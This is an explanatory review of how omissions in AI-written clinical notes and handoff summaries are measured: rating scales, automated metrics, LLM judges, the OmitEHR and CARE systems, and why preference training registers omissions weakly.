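The nine-item Physician Documentation Quality Instrument, or PDQI-9, is a common scale for rating clinicians' notes. A rater scores the note from 1 to 5 on each of nine qualities: up-to-date, accurate, thorough, useful, organized, comprehensible, succinct, synthesized and consistent. "Synthesized" means that the note reflects an understanding of the patient's status and an ability to plan care. The "thorough" item covers omissions. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, a trial that used the scale, describes a thorough note as "complete and free from omission".

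Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), several of whom worked at Epic, adapted the scale to AI summaries in *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument*. Their version, PDSQI-9, replaces "up-to-date" and "consistent" with items on whether the summary cites its sources and whether it avoids stigmatizing language. It keeps "thorough", which requires the summary to cover all pertinent patient issues.

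To validate PDSQI-9, the team had three language models summarize the records of 200 patients, each with three to five notes from earlier visits. Some prompts included instructions to make mistakes or leave things out, so that quality would vary. Seven physicians completed 779 evaluations, typically spending about ten minutes on each.

The reliability figures are higher for a panel of raters than for a single rater. The intraclass correlation for the averaged scores of several raters was 0.867 overall and 0.793 for "thorough". Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between individual raters (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.575 overall and 0.421 for "thorough". A hospital that relies on one reviewer's thoroughness score can therefore expect another reviewer to disagree fairly often.

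The scale clearly separated the best summaries from the worst. But the worst came from weaker models that the team had instructed to make errors, so this doesn't show that the scale can detect one missing fact in an otherwise good summary. Thoroughness scores fell as the source notes got longer, and raters disagreed more about them. The source notes had a median of about 3,000 words per patient, and a long hospital stay can produce far more.

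The thoroughness item can detect large differences between notes. NEJM Clinician describes a study led by the Veterans Health Administration in which 11 AI scribes and three clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five simulated visits. Six blinded raters scored each note on a ten-item version of PDQI-9. According to HealthDay, the AI notes scored lower on all ten items, with the largest gap (1.23 points) for thoroughness. In the scribe trial mentioned above, which compared 18 pairs of outpatient notes, the AI notes scored higher for thoroughness, averaging 4.56 against 3.94 for the clinicians' notes. A hospital can't tell from either kind of average whether the missing details were trivial or critical.

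### How an average hides an omission

Suppose a summary of the hypothetical 70-year-old would score 5 on all nine PDQI-9 items if it were complete. If the AI leaves out the repeat potassium test and a rater lowers "thorough" from 5 to 2, the total falls from 45 to 42 and the average from 5 to 4.67. Even the lowest thoroughness score, 1, would leave an average of 4.56.

Averaging over many summaries hides the problem further. If one summary in 20 has this flaw and the rest are perfect, the average score is 4.98.

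A summary can be well organized and accurate but still incomplete, so high scores on the other items don't make up for a low thoroughness score. In the PDSQI-9 validation, a factor analysis (which finds items that rise and fall together) mostly put "thorough" and "accurate" on separate factors, with "organized" and "succinct" on another.

An evaluator could give thoroughness more weight, but a note that scores 2 for thoroughness and 5 for everything else would average below 4 only if thoroughness counted more than four times as much as any other item.

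The table compares the plain average with two alternatives. The first requires a minimum score on every item, set here at 3. The second adds a separate pass-or-fail test. Clinicians list the patient's critical facts in advance, and a summary fails if any is missing or wrong.

| Summary | Average | At least 3 on every item | Critical facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete but clumsy, with 4 on four items and 5 on the rest | 4.56 | Pass | Pass |
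| Repeat test missing, "thorough" scored 2 | 4.67 | Fail | Fail |
| Repeat test missing, "thorough" scored 4 | 4.89 | Pass | Fail |

The complete summary has the worst average score of the three. A minimum score catches the missing test only if the rater notices the omission and treats it as serious. A rater who sees one missing line in a summary that covers everything else might reasonably give that summary a 4.

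The pass-or-fail test doesn't depend on that judgment, but someone has to list the critical facts before seeing the draft, and the list has to be short. In *Objectify, Don't Delete* (Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues, 2026), an AI judge found at least one omission in 97% of 1,446 notes from a commercial scribe, so a test that failed notes for any omission would fail almost all of them. The test also can't replace the other scores, because a summary that copied the whole chart would pass.

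Gupta and colleagues work at Suki, which sells the scribe. Fierce Healthcare's *As AI scribe adoption grows* reports that Suki researchers consider PDQI-9's holistic scoring the wrong approach to AI errors because it may miss omitted details and invented doses. Suki has an interest in promoting its own methods, but the criticism is arithmetically sound when evaluators report only a total or an average. The individual items are more informative, and Gupta and colleagues accept that the two scales can partly detect a missing dose through completeness scores.

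### What automated scores compare

Researchers often use automated scores because physicians' ratings take a long time. Many of these scores compare a draft with a reference note that a clinician wrote for the same patient. They usually measure both precision, the share of the draft that matches the reference, and recall, the share of the reference that matches the draft. A fact missing from the draft lowers recall if the reference contains it.

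ROUGE-1 counts the single words that a draft shares with a reference note, and ROUGE-2 counts the shared pairs of adjacent words. *Evaluating privacy leakages in LLM-driven ambient clinical documentation* defends ROUGE-1 recall as a practical measure for clinical notes because these notes usually give medications, findings and diagnoses in exact terms. That is a fair argument for using it to measure how much content a draft recovers overall, but ROUGE gives the words of a critical fact no more weight than any others.

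For example, a 100-word reference note for the 70-year-old includes "repeat potassium at 22:00". A draft that leaves out only these four words has a ROUGE-1 recall of 96%. A draft that instead includes "repeat potassium at 22:00 was normal" has a recall of 100% and a precision of 98%, since two of its 102 words are not in the reference. Combining precision and recall gives 0.98 for the omission and 0.99 for the fabrication, although the false result is the more dangerous error.

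BERTScore compares meaning instead of exact words. A language model represents each word in its context as a list of numbers, and the score depends on how close each word is to its nearest match in the other text. This avoids penalizing a draft for using synonyms. BERTScore recall can in principle drop when a draft omits a fact, but a similar word elsewhere in the draft may reduce the drop. For example, if the draft omits the repeat test, "potassium" in the reference's line about that test could still match "potassium" in the draft's account of the afternoon's treatment.

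Entailment-based checks use a model to estimate whether one text follows from another. SCALE, for example, splits the source record into chunks and estimates whether they support the statements in the summary. It can detect a fabrication but not an omission, because it only evaluates statements in the summary. A summary with only one true sentence could therefore get a perfect score.

Reversing the direction solves this problem. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) scores notes with FactEHR, which breaks two notes into individual claims and tests entailment both ways. If a claim in the reference doesn't follow from the draft, recall falls. The paper also uses MedCon, which measures overlap in clinical concepts and includes recall. Both metrics need a reference that contains the critical fact, and plain recall weights trivial and critical claims equally.

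Gupta and colleagues measured how much these scores change when a note loses a single detail. They took 36 reference notes from ACI-Bench, a public collection of clinic conversations with matching notes. In each note, they deleted every mention of one detail, such as a dose or the side of the body, then compared the result with the original. ROUGE-1 fell by 0.007 from a perfect 1, BERTScore by 0.005, and a simplified version of MedCon by 0.037. Deleting 15% of the words at random lowered ROUGE-1 by 0.081, so ROUGE-1 does respond to large losses.

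The omission was as easy to detect as possible in this test because nothing else in the note had changed. A real AI draft differs from its reference in many harmless ways. The AI notes that Hartman and colleagues tested averaged 0.494 on ROUGE-1, and nobody could pick out a drop of 0.007 among differences of that size.

### When metrics and physicians disagreed

In the emergency handoff study by Hartman and colleagues, the AI notes scored higher on every automated measure, but the physicians who read both sets rated them lower for completeness and safety.

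| Measure | AI notes | Physicians' notes |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 | 0.322 | 0.088 |
| BERTScore recall | 0.876 | 0.827 |
| SCALE | 0.691 | 0.456 |
| Completeness, rated by physicians (1 to 5) | 4.00 | 4.16 |
| Overall safety, rated by physicians (1 to 5) | 4.06 | 4.50 |

BERTScore recall is the most informative of these because it is the measure in the table that should fall when a draft omits something in the reference. It was still higher for the notes that physicians considered less complete.

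The choice of reference probably explains much of the reversal. The hospital's existing handoff notes varied in quality, so an informatics specialist and three emergency physicians spent 200 hours improving them. ROUGE and BERTScore compared the AI's notes and the physicians' notes with these curated versions. The AI had trained on 1,500 curated notes and learned to write like them, whereas the physicians wrote theirs during normal work. The large gap in ROUGE-2 may therefore reflect style more than content.

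The curated notes can't explain the SCALE result, because SCALE compared each summary with the source record. Hartman and colleagues point out that physicians use shorthand and jargon, which automated scores penalize, and include things they know that are not in the notes. If a physician had added an uncharted detail from a relative's phone call, SCALE would probably have counted it as unsupported, even if the ward needed to know it.

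### Why a clinician's note is a poor answer key

Even without differences in style, a score based on a reference note can be only as good as the note. For their study of LLM judges, Fox and colleagues had an AI model compare 98 reference notes with the transcripts of the same consultations. The notes came from ACI-Bench and PriMock57, a collection of mock British primary care consultations. It found at least one material discrepancy in every note, meaning one that could change how a reader understands or manages the patient. ACI-Bench notes averaged 7.1 discrepancies and PriMock57 notes 10.7, and 56% of the discrepancies were missing facts. Others were errors, unsupported statements and guesses recorded as certainties, such as "i think you've got a little contusion" written as a definite diagnosis.

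The 100% figure depends on a strict standard and a single AI auditor. The PriMock57 notes are also deliberately terse, which inflates the number of missing facts. But three clinicians found similar problems when they reviewed 40 ACI-Bench notes for Gupta and colleagues. After the team settled disagreements between the clinicians and an AI judge, every note lacked at least one fact it should have included, and 32 contained at least one unsupported sentence. In total, 368 of 2,062 facts (17.8%) were inappropriately missing. The person settling the disagreements could see the judge's findings, which may have influenced the result, but the clinicians had marked 334 missing facts on their own.

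An incomplete reference can reverse the effect of an omission on the score. If the reference note for the 70-year-old leaves out his penicillin allergy, a draft that includes the allergy loses precision because those words match nothing in the reference, while a draft that also omits it isn't penalized. The problem could well be worse for handoffs, where the natural reference is the outgoing doctor's summary. In the Yale recordings, these summaries often lacked basic information.

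### Checklists built from clinicians' feedback

Another approach is to replace broad items such as "thorough" with specific questions. Zhou, Giorgi and colleagues (2025), in *From Feedback to Checklists*, derived such questions from clinicians' written comments on notes from a commercial AI scribe. Most of the team worked at Abridge, which makes an AI scribe. A language model turned about 7,700 comments on the assessment and plan section into 97 yes-or-no questions. The team merged duplicates, removed questions that didn't apply to every visit or that an AI judge couldn't answer reliably, and chose 25 that covered most of the feedback with little overlap. A note's score is the share of questions it passes.

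The checklist worked better than a shorter, ten-question version written without feedback. Its scores fell more when the team damaged good notes, for example by deleting sentences. In 109 pairs of notes that experts had compared, the preferred note scored significantly higher on average with the checklist, but not with the ten-question version.

However, the 25 questions count equally, which brings back the averaging problem. Two of them concern medication details such as doses, so a note that lacks a critical dose might fail both and still score 92%. Zhou and colleagues suggest weighting the questions in future. Their filter removed a question about whether the plan covered all chronic conditions without important omissions, because some patients have no chronic condition, but it kept a broader question about covering all relevant issues.

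Gupta and colleagues argue that researchers should rewrite such questions instead of dropping them. In their version, an AI judge checks separately, for each fact from the conversation, whether the note inappropriately leaves it out. This produces an omission rate for the note, and the judge can also list the missing facts.

A general checklist also can't specify what matters for a particular patient. A summary of the 70-year-old could mention a kidney clinic appointment, and so satisfy a checklist item about follow-up, but omit tonight's potassium test. In 2022, Savkov and colleagues proposed checklists specific to each consultation, which avoid this problem but require someone to write a new list every time.

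Clinicians' feedback may be a poor guide to omissions. In the 1,446 commercial notes, the AI judge estimated that even those with the highest user rating left out about 21% of the facts discussed. It estimated that notes users had criticized for omissions lacked 27%, compared with 25% for other notes with comments. Many of these facts were probably minor, and the judge was imprecise. In the ACI-Bench notes, the clinicians had independently marked only 56% of the omissions it flagged. Dahlberg and colleagues (2026) are among the researchers studying how reliable such judges are with clinical text. A checklist built from complaints may also lack questions about the omissions clinicians most often miss.

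## Can an automated judge find what is missing?

Automated judges find false statements fairly well but miss most omissions. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to assess another model's output. When asked a general question, such as whether a note is complete, judges often do little better than chance. They do better if they first list the facts in the source record and then look for each one in the note. Even so, in one detailed test, the best method caught only 37% of the notes with a missing fact when false alarms were held to a tolerable rate.

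### Why language models overlook gaps

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 14 language models could identify which lines were missing from a copy of a document when they also had the original. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and proposed changes to software, and each copy had about a tenth of its lines deleted. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 score of 71.2 out of 100. F1 falls both when a model misses a deleted line and when it lists a line that is still there.

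The researchers also ran a reversed test on three of the models, inserting lines from Harry Potter into the poems. In another test, they deleted lines again but wrote "missing line" at each gap.

| Model | Inserted lines | Deleted lines | Deleted lines, gaps marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 99.5 | 73.5 | 87.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | about 99.5 | 32.8 | 60.7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | about 99.5 | 30.2 | 50.4 |

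Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the words in its input when generating the next word. A model can attend to an inserted line but not to a deleted one, because a deleted line leaves no words in the input. The better scores with marked gaps support this explanation but don't prove it, because a marker also shows where to look.

The models tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing, which is discouraging for anyone checking a handoff summary that omits only one critical fact.

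All 14 models are now old, and the website for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* still lists 71.2 as the top score. Current models may do much better, especially if they can run code, since a short program can compare two documents line by line. But a line-by-line comparison wouldn't help much with a handoff summary, which rewords and condenses the chart.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports a similar gap when models review answer keys. Three models of different sizes identified 71 to 86% of the wrong answers researchers had added. The two smaller models identified only 10% and 15% of the correct answers researchers had removed. The largest identified 38%, but it also proposed more than five unnecessary additions to each complete key.

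### A test with one planted error per note

Fox and colleagues tested whether judges of clinical notes have the same weakness. They did the study at Composo, a company that builds tools for evaluating AI systems, and they recommend a method they designed themselves. They have released the test notes, the prompts and the judges' verdicts.

Such a test needs notes in which a particular fact is known to be missing. Clinicians' reference notes already lack facts, so Fox and colleagues couldn't use them as they were. They had AI models list the facts in each consultation's transcript without seeing any note, then repair the clinician's note to match the list. Of the 98 repaired, or "clean", notes, 17 still failed the strictest check. The team then copied the clean notes and planted one error in each copy. This gave 500 pairs of clean and flawed notes, 298 with a fact removed and 202 with something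 added or altered.

Removing a fact completely was difficult because about a third of the facts appeared more than once in the note. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, only 71 passed verification. Most of the others failed because the fact was still there in some form or the note no longer read naturally. The researchers therefore also built pairs in which a fragment or a full restatement of the fact remains elsewhere in the note.

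They had AI models grade each fact's severity by asking these questions in order:

1. Would the next clinician plausibly do something different because of the error? If so, the fact is critical.
2. Does the error remove a safeguard or create a hidden risk? If so, the fact is critical.
3. Does the error materially weaken the note as a record? If so, the fact is supporting.
4. If none of these applies, the fact is peripheral.

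A grader who can't decide between two grades picks the lower one. The hypothetical patient's repeat potassium test would be critical on the first question, because a night doctor who doesn't know about it won't check the result.

Two AI graders using this rubric reached the kappa of 0.66 described above, compared with 0.18 without it. The models and the details also differed between those two runs, but in a rerun closer to the original comparison, graders using the rubric still reached 0.50 to 0.56, so the rubric probably explains most of the improvement.

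The rubric also made the graders more severe. One model rated 64% of a set of details critical with the rubric and 51% without it. A clinician outside the study later used the rubric to grade 12 errors from the team's audit of commercial scribes, without seeing the existing grades. Nine grades matched the existing ones exactly, and the other three were one step away.

### How eight judges did

The eight judge designs covered every combination of three choices:

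- The judge checks only whether the transcript supports the note, or also whether the note leaves out anything important.
- It answers yes or no, or gives a score from 0 to 10.
- It answers once, or eight times with the answers combined.

The main measure is how often a judge scores a flawed note below the same note without the flaw, with ties counting as half. A judge that guesses would get 0.5. The eight judge designs got 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content, but 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. Even when the missing fact was critical, the best design got only 0.68.

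These figures overstate how well the judges would work in a hospital, which has only one draft and no clean version to compare it with. On single notes, the best design flagged 8.3% of those with an omission and 6.5% of the clean ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Two designs that answered yes or no flagged 40 to 42% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the clean notes.

The results depend partly on the model. The team reran two of the eight GPT-based designs with a Gemini model. These scored 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions, again far below their scores on added or altered content (0.95 and 0.96). But the better Gemini judge flagged about 20% of single notes with omissions and at most 3.6% of clean ones, so it was of some practical use.

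The evidence is also less independent for omissions than for false statements. The best of the eight designs scored 0.83 on a separate collection of errors that physicians labeled, but that collection contains no omissions. For omissions, the benchmark relies on facts that AI models extracted from transcripts, with limited checks by clinicians. It also counts a fact as missing even if a good clinician might have left it out.

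### Why rewording and voting did not help

When the prompt also asked about completeness, the judges flagged more notes but still couldn't tell flawed notes from clean ones. Across the designs, the share they flagged rose from 1–10% to 5–42% for notes with omissions and from 1–9% to 6–32% for clean notes.

Rewording the judge's prompt had a small effect. Composo uses the judge in its own product, and the prompt included the line "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting the line did not help. Replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised the share of omissions caught from 16.4% to 25.6%. The judge flagged 12.1% of clean notes with either wording, and its score on pairs rose only to 0.56.

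Asking the judge eight times instead of once raised the score on pairs by an average of only 0.04. Voting can cancel out random errors, but it helps little if the judge misses the same omission each time.

Fox and colleagues also used an optimizer to rewrite the prompts. The best rewritten prompts seemed to perform better on the consultations used to select them, but the gains disappeared on new consultations.

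All these judges had to answer without reasoning first, which limits how well the results apply to current models. When one judge was allowed to reason at length, its score for omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.67. Its score for added or altered content also rose, so the gap between the two kinds of error remained.

### Checking one fact at a time

Judges did better when they had specific facts to look for. "Does the summary include a repeat potassium test at 22:00?" gives a judge something to search for and has a definite answer, unlike "Is anything missing?" MED-OMIT, the scoring method described above, also begins with a list of facts.

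In Fox and colleagues' method, a model lists about 39 facts from the transcript without access to the note. Another model removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the severity of the rest. A judge then classifies each remaining fact as fully present, partly present or absent from the note. The system flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

This method caught 24.6% of notes with omissions and 39.7% of notes missing a critical fact. It also flagged 2.7% of clean notes. Each flag identifies the missing fact.

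The final rule matters because averaging hides omissions here too. Clean notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and flawed notes contained 92.9%. In a subset of the pairs, flagging notes with a low average caught 7.6% of omissions. Applying the rule about critical facts to the same verdicts caught 20.6%, at the same false alarm rate.

The list helps a judge more when the judge gives a separate verdict on each fact. When the judge had the list but gave one overall score, its result on pairs rose from 0.57 to 0.63. With separate verdicts, the result rose to 0.79.

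A single prompt can do something similar. The optimizer wrote one that told the judge to list the transcript's facts and then check each one. This prompt was of little use until the researchers let the model reason at length. It then caught 36.9% of notes with omissions, and 58.9% of those missing a critical fact, while flagging 6.2% of clean notes. It cost about 5 cents per note, compared with 45 cents for the separate steps. However, it outputs only a score, so a clinician who sees the flag still has to find what is missing.

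The stepwise method resembles the way the team built the benchmark, which could give it an advantage. A cruder method with different prompts did about as well on omissions in pairs, so the advantage doesn't come from shared wording. But the cruder method also assumes that facts in the transcript belong in the note. In ten cases where the stepwise method and the best ordinary judge disagreed, a physician who was one of the paper's authors sided with the stepwise method every time, without knowing which was which.

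Both methods raised many more alarms on real output. The researchers tried them on 261 notes from commercial scribes. Their earlier audit had confirmed an omission in 87 of these and found no error of any kind in the other 174.

| Method | Test notes: omissions caught | Test notes: false alarms | Scribe notes: omissions caught | Scribe notes: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight designs | 8.3% | 6.5% | 29.9% | 9.8% |
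| Separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single prompt that lists facts first | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |

Some of these false alarms are probably real omissions, because the audit was strict about confirming omissions. With a stricter cutoff, the single prompt caught 32.2% of the confirmed omissions and flagged 5.2% of the other notes. A hospital would evidently have to set the cutoff using its own notes.

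Neither method works well when a fact is missing from one part of the note but appears elsewhere in it. The stepwise method caught none of 57 such cases and the single prompt caught four. Often this may not matter, since the reader can still find the fact. But if the repeat potassium test is left off the action list and appears only in a paragraph about the afternoon, a busy night doctor could easily miss it.

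Checking for missing facts doesn't replace checking for false ones. A draft that adds a made-up "normal" result to the repeat potassium test still mentions the test, so it can pass a check for omissions. On pairs with added or altered content, the stepwise method scored 0.66, lower than any of the eight ordinary designs.

### When the judge has to guess what belongs

A list helps only if it contains the right facts. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models as judges of whether chatbot answers to patients' medical questions were complete. The models used a three-point scale, a five-point scale based on potential harm, or a checklist specific to the question.

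The researchers measured how often a judge rated a complete answer above an incomplete one (the AUC, where 0.5 is again chance). On 540 answers in which clinicians had marked the omissions, the judges' AUCs were between 0.49 and 0.56. On 1,281 answers from HealthBench, a large public benchmark, the AUCs for the two rating scales were between 0.50 and 0.66. HealthBench is less direct evidence about clinicians' judgment, because a language model decided which of the clinicians' criteria each answer met. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to review at least 90% of all answers.

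Showing the judges examples made them flag more answers but didn't help them separate complete answers from incomplete ones. Rewording had the same effect in the study of clinical notes.

Checklists didn't help either. Judges with checklists scored 0.50 or 0.51 on the 540 answers. This is compatible with Fox and colleagues' results, because their checklists came from a transcript that established the facts. In the chatbot study, a model had to work out from the question what a good answer should contain.

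Even when a judge and a clinician agreed that an answer was incomplete, they often cited different omissions. They cited the same main omission in 24.6% of these cases and entirely different ones in 30.2%. These percentages are approximate because another language model compared the reasons. For a question about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician cited a missing warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge cited missing advice on when to stop exercising and which conditions make it unsafe. Rewriting answers to address the judge's criticisms could therefore make them longer without adding what the clinician wanted.

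Unlike answers to patients, handoff summaries have a source record. But a chart contains far more facts than a summary should, so a judge still has to decide which ones belong.

### OmitEHR: learning from past summaries

Lin and colleagues at Stanford take that decision from clinicians' past behavior. Their system, OmitEHR, checks AI-written hospital courses in five steps:

1. As described above, a language model labels each sentence from 5,000 past admissions by whether its content appears in the clinician's hospital course.
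2. A smaller model learns to predict these labels without seeing the hospital course. It uses the sentence's wording, its position, the type of note, how often the sentence recurs and what the surrounding sentences contain. Its prediction is the sentence's salience.
3. For a new patient, the smaller model ranks every sentence in the notes by salience and keeps the top 100, leaving out duplicates.
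4. An LLM judge checks whether the AI-written summary covers each of the 100 sentences.
5. The system flags the sentences that the summary doesn't cover.

Only step 4 needs a large language model for a new patient, and it always involves 100 sentences. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, checking a summary took about 20 seconds and cost 13 cents. Having the same model also rate every sentence for importance cost nearly seven times as much.

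In the review of 25 admissions described above, about a quarter of the top 100 sentences were missing from the AI's summary. For each patient, the two clinicians saw the ten highest-ranked missing sentences and ten chosen by the language model, without knowing which system had produced which list.

| Confirmed omissions per summary | OmitEHR | Language model rates importance |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed by at least one clinician | 5.6 | 3.3 |
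| Confirmed by both clinicians | 2.8 | 0.7 |

OmitEHR's advantage came from its lower-ranked candidates. At least one clinician confirmed the top candidate in 48% of cases for OmitEHR and 52% for the language model.

The review shows how many of the flagged sentences were useful, but not how many omissions the system failed to flag. It also included no decoys (sentences that clearly didn't belong in the summary), so we can't tell how readily the clinicians confirmed whatever they were shown. OmitEHR may not be better at judging salience in general, since the language model ranked salience about as well on 300 sentences that clinicians had labeled themselves.

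OmitEHR's main weakness is that it reproduces clinicians' habitual omissions. If doctors at a hospital rarely mention pending tests in the hospital course, the model will learn that pending tests have low salience and fail to flag them when an AI also leaves them out.

This could be a serious problem for handoffs at the end of a shift. A hospital course describes a completed stay, so there is little reason for it to include a blood test due at 22:00 on the second day. It may also leave out allergies, which often have their own section in the discharge summary. A model trained on hospital courses could therefore rank both of the hypothetical patient's critical facts low. Lin and colleagues suggest training on other kinds of summary. For a night handoff, these would be old sign-outs, but judging by the Yale recordings, many of them would probably lack this kind of information.

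### CARE: setting a limit on missed errors

CARE, the system by Bedi and colleagues described above, rates importance differently from OmitEHR, using a language model to score each sentence. It also sets its cutoffs from a limit on missed errors instead of checking a fixed number of sentences.

The first step is to collect summaries similar to those the hospital will check. A strong model (GPT-5) labels their errors, using clinicians' summaries as a guide to what is important. A cheaper model then scores every sentence five times, and CARE averages the scores. CARE then needs a threshold for how suspicious a score must be before it flags the sentence.

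For hallucinations, CARE answers this with conformal risk control, a statistical method that sets a threshold from labeled examples. CARE flags a summary sentence if its support score is at or below the threshold. A summary counts as a failure if it contains any hallucination that CARE didn't flag. Raising the threshold produces more flags and fewer failures. CARE picks the lowest threshold that satisfies:

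(number of failures + 1) / (number of examples + 1) ≤ limit

With 99 examples and a limit of 15%, at most 14 can be failures, since (14 + 1)/(99 + 1) is exactly 15%. Adding 1 to both numbers counts the next summary as a failure, which allows for the uncertainty of a small sample. If new summaries come from the same population as the examples, the chance that one contains an unflagged hallucination is then at most 15% on average. The method doesn't require the model's scores to be accurate probabilities, but poor scores lead to more flags.

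Omissions need a different method because they involve two thresholds, one for importance and one for coverage. When the researchers set the importance threshold properly but then added an arbitrary coverage threshold, the average share of omissions missed rose to between 19% and 50%, above the 15% limit.

CARE therefore sets both thresholds together, using a method called Learn-Then-Test. It goes through 441 pairs of thresholds in a fixed order, starting with those that show the most sentences. For each pair, a statistical test checks whether the examples are strong enough evidence that CARE would miss no more than 15% of omissions on average. CARE stops at the first pair that fails, then picks the pair that gives clinicians the least to read from those that passed. The chosen pair stays within the 15% limit with 95% confidence. This takes at least 19 examples, because even 18 examples with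 no missed omissions would not be strong enough evidence.

The method kept within its limits on all five sets of documents, with 2 to 10% of omissions missed on average. But the guarantee has several gaps that matter for handoffs:

- It applies to the average, not to each patient. In long documents, CARE failed to show at least one omission in 56 to 94% of cases.
- It gives every omission in a document the same weight, so a missed potassium test counts no more than a missed minor detail. Bedi and colleagues list weighting by severity as future work.
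- It depends on GPT-5's labels. When two clinicians labeled omissions in 15 clinic notes, CARE missed 6.7% by one clinician's labels and 21.0% by the other's.
- It may fail if the documents change. A hospital would need new examples before using CARE for a different kind of summary.

A hospital could probably combine OmitEHR and CARE, because CARE's method accepts scores from any model. OmitEHR would supply the salience scores, and CARE would set the thresholds. That would put a limit on missed omissions, but the definition of an omission would still come largely from what clinicians have written in the past.

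It is also unclear whether better flags lead to better summaries. In the preliminary study of CARE described above, clinicians also edited the summaries, and omissions, as measured by an automated check, fell by similar amounts with and without the flags.

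## Does preference training register omissions?

Preference training registers an omission only if whoever compares two summaries notices it, and even then the comparison doesn't record how much harm the omission could do. People do reward coverage when the source is short enough to read easily in full, but hospital records are much longer. In one blinded study, physicians liked AI-written and physician-written discharge summaries about equally, although the AI-written ones had twice as many omissions.

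### How preference training works

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, describe the standard method, which they used at OpenAI to train models to summarize posts from the website Reddit. It has three steps:

1. People read a post and two summaries of it, then choose the better summary.
2. A reward model learns from these choices to give any summary a score, r.
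3. The model in training writes new summaries, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring summaries more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, because the reward model's scores become unreliable for text unlike anything in the comparisons.

The second step assumes a fixed relation between scores and choices, known as the Bradley-Terry model:

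P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. A wins 50% of the time if the two scores are equal, 73% if its score is higher by 1, and 88% if it is higher by 2. For a pair in which the rater chose A, the reward model's loss is −log sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), which shrinks as A's score rises above B's.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) combines the second and third steps. Choi, Chae and colleagues (2024), in *Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback*, give its loss, which for a single pair is:

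loss = −log sigmoid(β × [log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B))])

Here π(A) is the probability that the model in training would write summary A from the source, and π₀(A) is the same probability for the model before this training. The loss shrinks as training raises the probability of A relative to B. A higher β keeps the model closer to where it started. DPO needs no separate reward model, but it learns from the same comparisons, so it also misses whatever they fail to capture.

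### A direction but no size

When a physician prefers summary A to summary B, the training data record the same result whether B left out a life-threatening allergy or merely had a clumsy sentence.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no training method that relies only on such comparisons can always find the best available model. In their example, one model fixes a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and another has slightly better style on two other prompts. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, although the medical fix is worth 100 points and each style improvement only 0.2.

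The gap between two reward scores depends on how consistently raters choose one text over the other, not on how much better that text is. Whitfill and Slocum point out that nearly everyone would prefer a text without an obvious spelling mistake, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice. The reward formula gives both improvements the same large gap.

### A worked example

Suppose raters compare two summaries of the hypothetical 70-year-old that are identical except that one leaves out the repeat potassium test. A rater notices the omission with probability d, and then always chooses the complete summary. A rater who doesn't notice chooses the complete summary with probability q. The probability that a rater chooses the complete summary is P = d + (1 − d)q, and the reward gap that predicts this probability is ln(P/(1 − P)).

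The table uses invented values and adds a fabrication for comparison.

| Flaw in the losing summary | d | q | Sound summary wins | Learned reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing critical fact | 0.2 | 0.5 | 60% | 0.41 |
| Fabrication | 0.6 | 0.5 | 80% | 1.39 |
| Missing critical fact, and unaware raters favor brevity | 0.2 | 0.35 | 48% | −0.08 |

In the last row, training would slightly favor leaving out the potassium test. With d at 0.2, training favors the omission whenever q is below 37.5%. If more than half of raters notice a flaw, the gap can't be negative, whatever the others prefer.

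The calculation doesn't account for how harmful an omission is. If raters noticed that a summary left out a kidney stone from 20 years ago as often as they noticed the missing potassium test, both omissions would get a gap of 0.41.

Raters may not notice fabrications three times as often as omissions, since physicians in the planted-error experiment described above caught similar shares of both. But raters who prefer shorter summaries would still penalize fabrications more, because omitting a fact shortens a summary and inventing one lengthens it. Suppose raters notice either flaw 30% of the time and otherwise choose the shorter summary 65% of the time. The gap is then 0.18 for the omission and 1.13 for the fabrication.

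Rare omissions also have little effect on the average reward, which training maximizes. If one summary in 20 lacks a critical fact, fixing these omissions raises the average reward by 0.41/20, or about 0.02. Smoother prose that wins 55% of comparisons raises it by 0.20, ten times as much, because it improves every summary.

Developers often use a language model instead of people to make the comparisons. A reward model that learned from the eight judge designs Fox and colleagues tested would have a gap of 0 to 0.53 for omissions and 1.32 to 2.75 for false statements, based on the judges' results on pairs of notes described above. Judges that reason before they answer should do somewhat better on both.

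### What blinded physicians preferred

*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) compares two accounts of each of 100 hospital stays at the University of California, San Francisco. GPT-4 Turbo wrote one from the clinical notes, and the other came from the original discharge summary. Twenty-two senior physicians compared the two without knowing which was which, and hospital physicians checked both against the notes for errors.

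| Average per account | AI | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (1 to 5) | 3.67 | 3.77 |
| Comprehensiveness (1 to 5) | 3.72 | 4.13 |
| Concision (1 to 5) | 4.01 | 3.70 |
| Coherence (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.01 |
| Omissions | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Hallucinations | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Overall potential for harm (0 to 7) | 0.84 | 0.36 |

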